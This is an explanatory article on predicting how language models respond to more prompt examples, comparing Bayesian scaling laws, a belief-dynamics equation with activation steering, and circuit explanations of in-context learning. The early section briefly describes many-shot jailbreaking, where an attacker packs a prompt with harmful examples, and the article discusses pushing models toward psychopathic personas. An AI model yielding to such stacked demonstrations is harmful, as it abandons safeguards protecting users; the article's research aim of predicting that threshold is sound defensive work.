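# Predicting how language models respond to more prompt examples: Bayesian belief models and circuit explanations

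## What is being predicted, and the two kinds of explanation

In-context learning occurs when examples in a language model's prompt change its behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure how examples shift those probabilities, but predicting the shift is harder. Some researchers predict it with short equations that treat the model as if it were updating a belief. Others try to explain the shift by tracing the internal parts of the model that process the examples.

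Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three open models of three to four billion parameters on prompts of this kind:

```
The train was late and the seats were dirty -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
The hotel lost our booking twice -> bar
The garden was lovely in the evening light -> foo
My parcel arrived broken ->
```

Complaints carry the label bar and compliments carry foo, so the right continuation is bar. Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, never attached those meanings to the two words, and the model can get them only from the lines above. The number of lines matters a great deal. With one example of each class the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, with two of each 60–80% of the time, and with six of each 96%. (A score below one half is possible because the model may continue with something other than either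 label.)

Some behaviours need more examples in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave chat models up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement. Each question was already answered to match one persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, that chat models normally avoid. As the examples accumulated, the probability of a persona-matching answer rose slowly, then quickly as it passed one half, and then levelled off. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same pattern. An attacker fills a prompt with examples of a harmful behaviour until the model follows them, and a developer would like to predict how many examples that takes.

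### Shots, log-odds and margins

A *shot*, or demonstration, is one worked example in the prompt, here one sentence with its label. N is the number of shots. The *learning curve* plots the probability of the demonstrated answer against N. The *crossover point*, N\*, is the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than its alternative.

Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so both research groups use logarithms. The *log-odds* of an answer with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero when p = 0.5.

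| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |

The unit is the *nat*, which means the logarithm is natural, so adding one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Gao and Gao score their prompts by the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, also in nats. At a margin of 2, the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

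Margin and log-odds agree when the two labels share all the probability, but can differ greatly when they don't. Suppose a model gives bar 30%, foo 4%, and spreads the rest over other words. The margin is about +2, a clear preference for bar over foo, but the log-odds of bar is about −0.8 because bar has less than half the total probability. Any comparison of results in margins with results in probabilities has to account for this difference.

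### Why adding evidence gives an S-shaped curve

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change with evidence. Let c be a concept, such as "bar marks complaints and foo marks compliments", let c′ be the alternative, and let x be the examples in the prompt. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} \times \frac{p(c)}{p(c')}$$

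The last factor is the prior odds, which represent the belief before any examples. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the examples are under each concept. Strong evidence can still leave a belief weak if the prior odds are low. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and a sign that is ten times as likely in people who have it. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by ten, which raises them to only about 1 to 1,500.

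Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log-odds after the examples equal the prior log-odds plus the evidence. If the examples are independent given the concept, the evidence is also a sum, with one term per example. The order of the examples then doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability.

The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), converts the log-odds L back to a probability, and this conversion gives the curve its S shape. If a model has a prior log-odds of −4 and every example adds exactly 1 nat, its log-odds after 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 shots are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the values in the five rows of the table. The first two examples raise the probability by 10 percentage points, the next two by 38, the next two by 38 again, and the last two by 10. In general, the slope of the curve is the evidence per example times p(1−p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and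 approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

A belief that starts at even odds shows only the upper half of the S. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives an example in which five independent observations each double the odds. The probability rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, by less each time, while the log-odds rises by a constant amount.

In the worked example, the crossover comes at four shots, which is the prior deficit of 4 divided by the evidence of 1 per shot. Halving the evidence per shot or doubling the prior deficit to 8 would move it to eight shots. The crossover point alone therefore can't show whether a model has a lower prior or gains less evidence from each example. The two curves do differ elsewhere. After four shots, the model with weaker evidence gives the demonstrated answer 12% of the time, while the model with the lower prior gives it only 1.8% of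 the time.

Real models may not weigh every example equally. Bigelow and colleagues model evidence as growing more slowly than the number of examples, N, which stretches the curve but keeps it S-shaped.

### The parts of a transformer

Current circuit work on in-context learning concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position. It starts as the token's original vector, and each layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron),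 which works on each position separately.

An *attention head* multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At position i it takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts these scores into weights with the *softmax* function (leaving out a scaling constant):

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

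The head then uses those weights to average the values, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values determine what information it gets from them. In the foo and bar prompt, a head at the final arrow could match the class of the parcel sentence to that of the earlier complaints and retrieve their label. This kind of lookup is the core of Gao and Gao's circuit.

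After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For two single-token labels, the softmax denominator cancels, so the margin is the difference between their logits. When two answers share the probability, any mechanism that adds a roughly constant amount to their logit difference with each example will produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a prior or a likelihood. This is a reason to be cautious about treating such a curve as a sign of Bayesian inference.

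Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. When a head has no useful information to retrieve, it tends to put its weight on one fixed position, usually the first token, called the *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink keeps a model from mixing information across positions too much. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need a sink to solve some tasks. In the proof's task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever the trigger is absent. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink forms in at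 least one layer, at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the same task without a sink. The sink matters for learning curves because it lets a model leave its examples unused. Gao and Gao found that label-copying heads fall back on the sink when no label in the prompt repeats.

Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. *Patching* copies an activation (any intermediate vector) from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved version, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each component locates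 the parts that handle the landmark, but misses parts that respond only to the sentence being in English, because both prompts are in English. The direction of copying determines whether the experiment tests for sufficiency or necessity. Activations are sufficient for the behaviour if they restore the answer in a run that lacked it, and necessary if replacing them destroys the answer, and a component can meet either condition without meeting the other.

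*Ablation* replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, either zero or its average over many prompts, to see what the model loses. This can understate the component's importance because other heads sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. They also warn that patching results hold only for the range of prompts tested.

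Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations while it runs. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the strength. Researchers often build the vector by taking the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting groups of examples, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

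### Behavioural laws and circuit explanations

A *behavioural law* takes a list of shot counts and the probability measured at each, and outputs a curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes one whose constants stand for the prior over tasks, the probability of an example under each task, and the efficiency of learning from examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose another that also takes steering strength as an input. Researchers can fit the constants using only a model's outputs.

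These laws are convenient, but they describe averages. Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of examples for each setting and fitted their four constants to the average behaviour. Arora and colleagues derive their law by assuming that all the examples in a prompt are identical, so the wording of a sentence and its place in the prompt cannot affect the prediction.

A *circuit explanation* is based on the model's weights and its activations on chosen prompts, with and without patching and ablation. It consists of a set of components and an account of what each one reads from the residual stream, what it adds, and which other components use the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit need not be the smallest set of components that performs the task.

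To predict points on a learning curve, such as the probability at 40 shots, one needs to know which heads are involved and how each head's contribution changes with the number of shots, N. Gao and Gao describe part of this change with a softmax formula for the attention that a label-copying head gives to the matching examples.

The two kinds of explanation could both be right about the same model. The "evidence per example" in a behavioural law might be the total that a group of attention heads adds to the logit difference, in which case the circuit would explain where that constant comes from. But a smooth average curve could also come from several processes, none of which resembles a belief.

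### Four things to predict

Success at one kind of prediction says little about success at another, so it helps to keep four apart.

1. A shot count between measured ones. Someone who has measured the curve at 8 and 16 shots may want its value at 12. This is interpolation, and several quite different formulas with a few free constants manage it about equally well.

2. A larger shot count than any measured. Arora and colleagues test this by fitting each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve and scoring it on the remaining 95%. A developer who can afford to test only short prompts, and worries about long ones, needs this kind of prediction.

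3. A different prompt with the same number of shots. A law whose only input is N gives the same answer for every twelve-shot prompt. When Gao and Gao merely reordered the examples, the average margin stayed where it was, but on half of the prompts the margin moved by more than a nat. Starting from even odds between two labels, one nat takes the probability from 50% to 73%.

4. The effect of an intervention, such as adding a steering vector or ablating a set of heads. Bigelow and colleagues predict how many fewer examples a model needs once steering pushes it towards a persona, and Gao and Gao measure how far the margin falls without particular heads. A behavioural law can cover only the interventions for which it has a term, and a circuit only those that act on components someone has traced.

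## Bayesian scaling laws for the learning curve

The Bayesian account was first proposed to explain why in-context learning happens at all. Models are pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text, which looks little like a list of unrelated worked examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traced the ability to the coherence of documents. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts its next word better once it has inferred what kind of text it is reading. The same skill helps with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". A model that has inferred the hidden *concept* shared by all three items will continue with "Polish".

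### Inference over hidden concepts

In this account, the model's prediction is an average over the concepts it might be dealing with, each weighted by how strongly the prompt supports it:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. There is reason to expect a trained model to come close to it, because if every training sequence comes from a task drawn at random from some mixture, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the posterior predictive for that mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result amortized inference, because the model learns the rule once in training and then reuses it on each new prompt. The model only has to produce the same outputs as Bayes' rule from the same inputs, and doesn't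 have to carry out the same steps.

The prior here is how common each task was in the training data. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives more weight to unusual tasks, makes it easier for a model to identify the right task when the test tasks differ from the training ones. But it also hurts generalization when training data are limited.

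Xie and colleagues also worked out how fast the wrong concepts should become unlikely. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, this relative likelihood shrinks exponentially. With r = −1.1, each example cuts it to a third of its previous value, and ten examples cut it to about 1/60,000.

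The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely in any biography, so the joins between examples add misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept θ\* still wins if, for every other concept θ,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up the evidence from the k tokens of one example. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the right concept. The right side bounds the error caused by an example's unnatural start and the delimiter before it. Longer examples help because they add evidence without increasing this error. When the condition holds, accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity, but the result doesn't determine the shape of the curve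 before that limit.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyzed prompts with a finite number of examples. They split a model's error into the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. They proved that uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially with the number of examples, which leaves only the difficulty of the task itself. The proof covers regression tasks and a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. Such a transformer can't pick out the examples that match the query, which is the central operation in Gao and Gao's circuit.

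### The GINC test data

Nobody knows the true mixture of tasks in web text, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language, GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), in which they set the mixture themselves. Its documents come from hidden Markov models, which move at random through a series of unseen states and emit a token from each. In GINC, a state pairs one of ten entities (like Einstein) with one of ten properties (like nationality), and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same between steps while the property changes, roughly as in a biography. A concept is a set of transition probabilities between properties. The training data mix five concepts equally across 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total.

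A GINC prompt joins up to 64 short sequences, all from one concept, and the model has to supply the last token of a further sequence. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Control experiments gave stronger evidence that in-context learning in GINC is very much like choosing among concepts the model already knows. Models trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples. In-context learning also failed in models trained on random transitions, even though they had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, and in models trained on the normal mixture when the prompt came from a concept outside it.

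Attention wasn't essential either, since LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, beat the transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples of ten tokens each, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7%. The belief account is a claim about what a trained predictor computes, and quite different architectures can apparently compute it.

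Large pretrained models can do more than the GINC models did. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences of up to 2,048 observations from newly generated hidden Markov models, in 234 settings. When the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state didn't stay the same for too long, the models' accuracy approached that of an algorithm given the true parameters. This is good evidence of near-optimal prediction, but weaker evidence of Bayesian inference. Dai and colleagues suggest a different explanation, spectral learning, which estimates the quantities needed for prediction from statistics of the observations, without comparing candidate tasks.

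### From Bayes' rule to a learning curve

Much work had described in-context learning as Bayesian, but Arora and colleagues noticed that no one had used the idea to predict the learning curve. Their derivation starts from an idealized learner that knows M tasks. Task m has a prior probability ρₘ and assigns a probability to each possible example. The learner treats each whole example as one symbol.

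After a prompt D of N examples, Bayes' rule gives the belief in task m. Because the examples are independent given the task, their probabilities multiply:

$$p(T_m\mid D) = \frac{\rho_m \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(D_i\mid T_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(D_i\mid T_j)}$$

To predict the next example, the learner averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by these beliefs. In general the result depends on which examples the prompt holds. Arora and colleagues remove that dependence by assuming that all the examples are the same symbol. If task m gives that symbol probability Pₘ, each product becomes a power, Pₘ to the N, and predicting one more copy adds one more factor of Pₘ to the top of the fraction:

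$$p(N) = \frac{\sum_{m} \rho_m\, P_m^{\,N+1}}{\sum_{m} \rho_m\, P_m^{\,N}}$$

This is the basic law. Each term in the denominator is a task's prior multiplied by its track record on N examples.

Fitting the scaling law directly requires many constants. With M tasks, there are M priors and M² probabilities, since each task assigns a probability to the examples of every task, including its own. Only the M probabilities that tasks assign to their own examples appear directly in the data, as the levels the curves eventually reach. The others have to be inferred from the shape of the curves, which increases the risk of overfitting. Arora and colleagues therefore tie the probabilities together so that each task needs just two, one for a matching example and one for a mismatched one. They also multiply N by an efficiency coefficient, K, shared by all the tasks. This leaves 3M + 1 constants, or 16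 for the five concepts of GINC, compared with 31 without tying.

For a single learning curve, with a plus sign for the demonstrated task and a minus sign for the alternatives taken together, the practical law is

$$p(N) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{KN+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{KN+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{KN} + \rho^- (P^-)^{KN}}$$

A little algebra puts it in terms of log-odds, with σ for the sigmoid function:

$$p(N) = P^- + (P^+ - P^-)\;\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K N \ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)$$

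The sigmoid's input is the sum of the prior log-odds and the evidence, and each shot adds K ln(P⁺/P⁻) of evidence. The rest of the formula rescales the S-curve to run between P⁻ and P⁺ instead of 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of 0.01 and the alternative has a prior of 0.99. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 under the demonstrated task and 0.3 under the alternative. With K = 1, each example multiplies the odds on the demonstrated task by 0.9/0.3 = 3.

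| Shots | Belief in the demonstrated task (K = 1) | Answer probability (K = 1) | Answer probability (K = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 16 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The probability of the answer starts at 0.31 even though the learner's belief in the task is close to zero, because the alternative also produces that answer 30% of the time. For the same reason, the answer's probability passes 0.5 after about 3.6 shots, while the belief takes about 4.2. A crossover point read from a model's outputs can therefore come before the belief in the demonstrated task passes 0.5.

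Each constant changes the curve in its own way:

- P⁺ is the ceiling. More examples can't lift the answer above 0.9 here, however certain the learner becomes.
- P⁻ is close to the starting level when the prior is low. It also affects the speed, because a smaller P⁻ makes each matching example more informative.
- The prior slides the curve sideways. Lowering it tenfold, to 0.001, delays the whole rise by only 2.1 shots and leaves its shape alone.
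- K stretches the curve. At K = 0.5 every level takes twice as many shots, so the answer reaches 0.57 after eight shots instead of four.

The law is appealing mainly because its constants have these separate roles. If the fitted constants measure what they are supposed to, a researcher could tell from outputs alone whether fine-tuning had changed a model's prior or its knowledge of a task. Telling K apart from P⁻ takes some care, though, because the two jointly set the evidence per shot and only the low end of the curve separates them. If a model already does well after one or two examples, a small K with a low P⁻ may fit about as well as a larger K with a higher P⁻.

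### Where real prompts break the assumptions

The law treats a prompt as N copies of one example, although no useful prompt looks like that. Arora and colleagues defend this simplification by saying that their law, like its rivals, describes average behaviour, but averaging also changes the shape of a curve. Suppose two prompts leave a learner with log-odds of −3 and +1. The average log-odds is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%, while the average of the two probabilities is 39%. When the law is fitted to averaged data, at least one parameter, probably K, has to shift to compensate for this difference.

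Repeating an example doesn't seem to help as much as adding a new one either. In a side experiment with GPT-3 on a word-completion test, Xie and colleagues got 69.8% accuracy with five short examples, 69.6% when they repeated those five to make ten, and 71.4% with ten different ones. The differences are small, but the law as derived counts a repeated example as much as a new one.

The second false assumption is that one example produces one update. Models read token by token, and a long example can carry more information than a short one. K allows for this. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues fitted K values of 1.54 on a logic test, 0.22 on true-or-false factual claims, and between 0.03 and 0.07 on three sets of personality questions. At K = 0.067, the fitted value for one of the personality sets, the probability of the answer in the worked example would need about 53 shots to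 pass one half, instead of 3.6.

A K that small is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian interpretation, because Bayes' rule applied to independent examples gives K = 1. One can interpret a lower value as the number of independent examples each shot is equivalent to, which is reasonable when shots overlap in content. But this is still a correction estimated from the data, because the derivation doesn't predict its size.

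The order of the examples also doesn't affect the ideal learner's predictions, but it did affect the accuracy of the GINC transformers, even though their training data closely matched the theory. Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 orders, and accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set.

Finally, the law predicts that the curve can only rise or stay flat, because every additional matching example shifts belief towards the tasks that predict it best. But real curves sometimes fall. In one version of GINC, accuracy was worse with a few examples than with none and recovered only later. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format lowers accuracy at first, as the misleading joins in their theory would suggest. Arora and colleagues saw many models get worse near the end of their context window (the maximum length of text a model can take in),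 so they left out the last 10% of it before fitting.

### The rival formulas

In 2024 researchers reported power laws for prompts with hundreds of examples or more, among them Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, who had a Llama model predict simulated physical systems from up to about a thousand past states. Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with a power law and two relatives. All three rivals are formulas for the loss, L, which is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability:

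$$\text{Power:}\quad L = A N^{-\alpha} + B$$

$$\text{Bounded power:}\quad L = A\,(1 + N/N_c)^{-\alpha} + B$$

$$\text{Logistic:}\quad L = \frac{A}{1 + (N/N_c)^{\alpha}} + B$$

B is the loss that remains after unlimited examples, A sets the size of the improvement, and α sets its pace. In the last two formulas, the improvement begins around N_c shots. The plain power law goes to infinity as N approaches zero, so it can't describe a model that already has some chance of the right answer without examples. The other two formulas level off both as N approaches zero and as N grows large.

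The logistic law is the most similar to the Bayesian one, since both use the sigmoid function, but the logistic law applies it to the logarithm of N rather than to N itself. Going from 4 shots to 8 therefore changes the sigmoid's input in the logistic law by the same amount as going from 40 to 80. In the Bayesian law, the second step changes the input ten times as much as the first.

None of the three competing laws has a term for a prior or a likelihood. The power and bounded laws came from earlier work on many-example prompts. Arora and colleagues added the logistic law because the bounded law's flat ends reminded them of the logistic function, so it has almost no theory behind it. That makes it a useful control, because if it fits as well as the Bayesian law, the Bayesian law's fit can't be due to its Bayesian part.

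### How well each law fits

Arora and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers from scratch on GINC, using about the same amount of computation for each. Models with one or two layers didn't learn in context, which left five sizes. They tested each with examples of 3, 5, 8 and 10 tokens, recorded the probability of the correct last token at every shot, and fitted each law to all the points. They scored each fit by its root-mean-square error in probability divided by the mean probability, so 0.03 means a typical error of 3% of the mean.

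They then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets: a true-or-false test of factual claims, a logic test, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions, and a safety benchmark. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many shots as the context window would hold.

| Law | Constants for five tasks | Error on GINC | Average error on real models |
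| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.1628 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.1599 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1637 |
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.1675 |

In the GINC column, the rival laws do slightly better than the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law has the highest or joint highest error in 19 of the 20 combinations of model size and example length, but in 15 of them its error is within 0.001 of the best law's. It also uses four fewer constants than the logistic and bounded laws. Removing the tying nearly doubles the number of constants but lowers the error only to 0.0269.

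On the real models, most of the differences between laws are not statistically significant, but the logistic law does significantly better than the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law's small lead over the two power laws is not significant, and it depends on a single model, Gemma 7B, on the safety benchmark. There the Bayesian law has an error of 0.42, and the two power laws have errors of 0.58 and 0.63. The safety benchmark dominates the averages because its errors reach 1.2, while those on the other datasets stay below 0.2. Without it, the average error is about 0.071 for the Bayesian law, 0.070 for the power law and 0.0675 for the other two.

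Some of the remaining error is probably scatter that no smooth curve could fit. On the logic test with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all four laws have the same error, 0.1278. When the data can't distinguish the laws, ranking them by average error doesn't mean much.

The better argument for the Bayesian law comes from its fitted constants. GINC uses its five concepts equally, so the correct prior for each is 0.2, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. The logistic law has no constant to check against the training mixture in this way. However, the true prior is unknown for web-trained models, so this check is possible only when researchers made the data themselves. The fitted K also generally rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence. When Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 5% of each GINC curve, the Bayesian law had the lowest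 error.

### Compatible with Bayes

Arora and colleagues call a Bayesian interpretation "compatible" with how real models behave, but say they have not proved it, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well. They add that the theoretical proofs concern toy models much simpler than natural language. They also say that exact Bayesian reasoning over web-scale data may be beyond current models, though these models could still behave in an approximately Bayesian way.

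That caution is right. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three distinct mechanisms that generate learning curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that the curve doesn't reveal the learner's internal structure. Close fits aren't rare either. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models the performance of 12 Llama-2 models as a function of training compute and context length, with an average error of 0.010 on arithmetic problems. The GINC priors are stronger evidence than any of these fits because they could have counted against the Bayesian reading. A fitted prior of 0.8 for one of five equally common concepts would have done so, even if the curve had passed through every point.

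The law's approach to the ceiling looks wrong for long prompts. Once the learner is nearly certain, each further shot shrinks the remaining distance to the ceiling by a constant factor. In the worked example the factor is three, so going from 8 shots to 16 makes the distance more than 6,000 times smaller. Under a power law with α = 1, the same doubling only halves the excess loss. Changing K can't fix this, because it alters the factor but leaves the approach exponential. A learner with many rival tasks could look more like a power law over a limited range, because it would eliminate some rivals quickly and others slowly, but the two-task form has only one rival to eliminate. This mismatch is why Bigelow and colleagues let evidence grow more slowly than N, as N raised to a power less than one.

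## Belief dynamics: one equation for examples and steering

Arora and colleagues' law covers examples only. Bigelow and colleagues wanted to predict what a model does when its prompt fills up with examples while someone also adds a steering vector to its activations. Their equation, which they posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, has a term for each:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

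Here p is the probability of the answer that fits the target concept, such as a persona. N is the number of shots, and m is the steering magnitude, the number of copies of the steering vector that the researcher adds. (The formula for steering in the first section wrote this strength as α, which has a different job here.) The other four symbols are constants that the researcher fits to data:

- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as the model's prior.
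- a is the number of nats that one unit of steering adds.
- γ sets the size of the evidence.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns from further examples diminish. At α = 0, every example counts equally.

The equation treats belief in the persona and the probability of giving the persona's answer as the same thing, so p can range from 0 to 1. Arora and colleagues' law has a separate floor and ceiling. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) restores both and applies the equation to models that infer graph structure from context. It also proposes that b arises because a more complex hypothesis needs more evidence to overcome its prior.

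### Evidence from counted labels

The derivation starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule, with the persona as the concept c and everything else grouped as c′. For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues use a rule from a 2008 model of how people learn concepts. Under this rule, each label that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount.

In these prompts, every answer matches the persona. After N examples, the log-likelihood of c is still zero because no answer has contradicted it, while the log-likelihood of c′ is proportional to −N because all N answers have contradicted it. The difference between the two log-likelihoods therefore grows linearly with N, as in the first section's worked example.

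The same rule covers prompts with mixed labels, where the evidence depends on the number of matching labels minus the number of contrary ones. Twelve matching and four contrary labels would count as eight matching ones, before any discount for length. But the experiments contained no contrary labels, so they don't test this part of the derivation.

### The discount

Straight-line evidence makes a model certain too quickly, so Bigelow and colleagues build in the power law that earlier studies had reported for long prompts. They suppose that the loss on the nth example exceeds its final level by A/n^α. Summed over N examples, the excess is

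$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

They divide this by N, the total from the label-counting rule, and call the result the discount factor, τ(N) = γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Multiplying N by τ(N) gives γN^(1−α), the last term of the equation.

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N. It is 1 nat after one example, 2 after four, 3 after nine and 4 after sixteen. The sixteenth example adds only 0.13 nats.

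The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), and not from Bayes' rule, which gives α = 0 for independent examples. They trained small transformers on artificial mixtures of tasks. During training, the transformers moved between memorizing the tasks they had seen and generalizing to new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted these moves with a Bayesian model, to which they added the power law as an explicit assumption about how neural networks learn from more training data. Bigelow and colleagues apply the power law to examples in a prompt instead of training data.

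The derivation has two weak points. The first is that it divides by N, where N is supposed to be the total loss of a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner stops incurring loss once it has identified the persona. If its prior log-odds for the persona are −4 and the persona fixes every label, its total loss can't exceed about 4 nats, however many examples it sees. A total loss of N would come from a learner that never gives up the alternative.

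The other weak point is that the finished equation doesn't reproduce the power law it started from. The discount slows the approach to certainty, but once the log-odds is well above zero, the loss is close to e^(−log-odds), which falls faster than a power law. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, going from 64 shots to 128 makes the loss about 27 times smaller, whereas a power law with the same α would reduce it by only 29%.

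So α, like K in Arora and colleagues' law, is a correction estimated from the learning curves. Overlap between examples might also justify it. *Belief or Circuitry?* describes α as the diminishing return from correlated observations. If so, α should be larger for a prompt of near-identical statements than for a varied one.

### Steering as a constant shift

The steering term is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model's activations are sums of directions, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly that concept is present. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that these directions are nearly orthogonal, so that changing one concept barely affects the others.

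Let v be the residual stream at some layer and d the direction for the persona. If a linear classifier can read the model's belief from v using weights that point along d, the log-odds is d·v plus a constant. Adding m copies of d changes it to

$$d\cdot(v + m\,d) = d\cdot v + m\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The increase is the term a·m, where a is the squared length of d. It doesn't depend on what v was before, so steering should add the same number of nats to an empty prompt as to one with a hundred examples. Since a real steering vector is only an estimate of d, Bigelow and colleagues fit a to the data.

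The steering vector is the difference between the average last-token activation on questions with the persona's answer and the average on questions with the opposite answer. This method is called contrastive activation addition. At m = 1, steering adds this difference once.

(One equation in the paper, for prompts without steering, has minus signs inside the sigmoid that would make the persona less likely with every example. They conflict with the paper's definition of the posterior and with its final equation, and the signs here follow the latter two.)

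### The crossover formula

At the crossover point the log-odds is zero, so setting the right side of the equation to zero and solving for N gives its location:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

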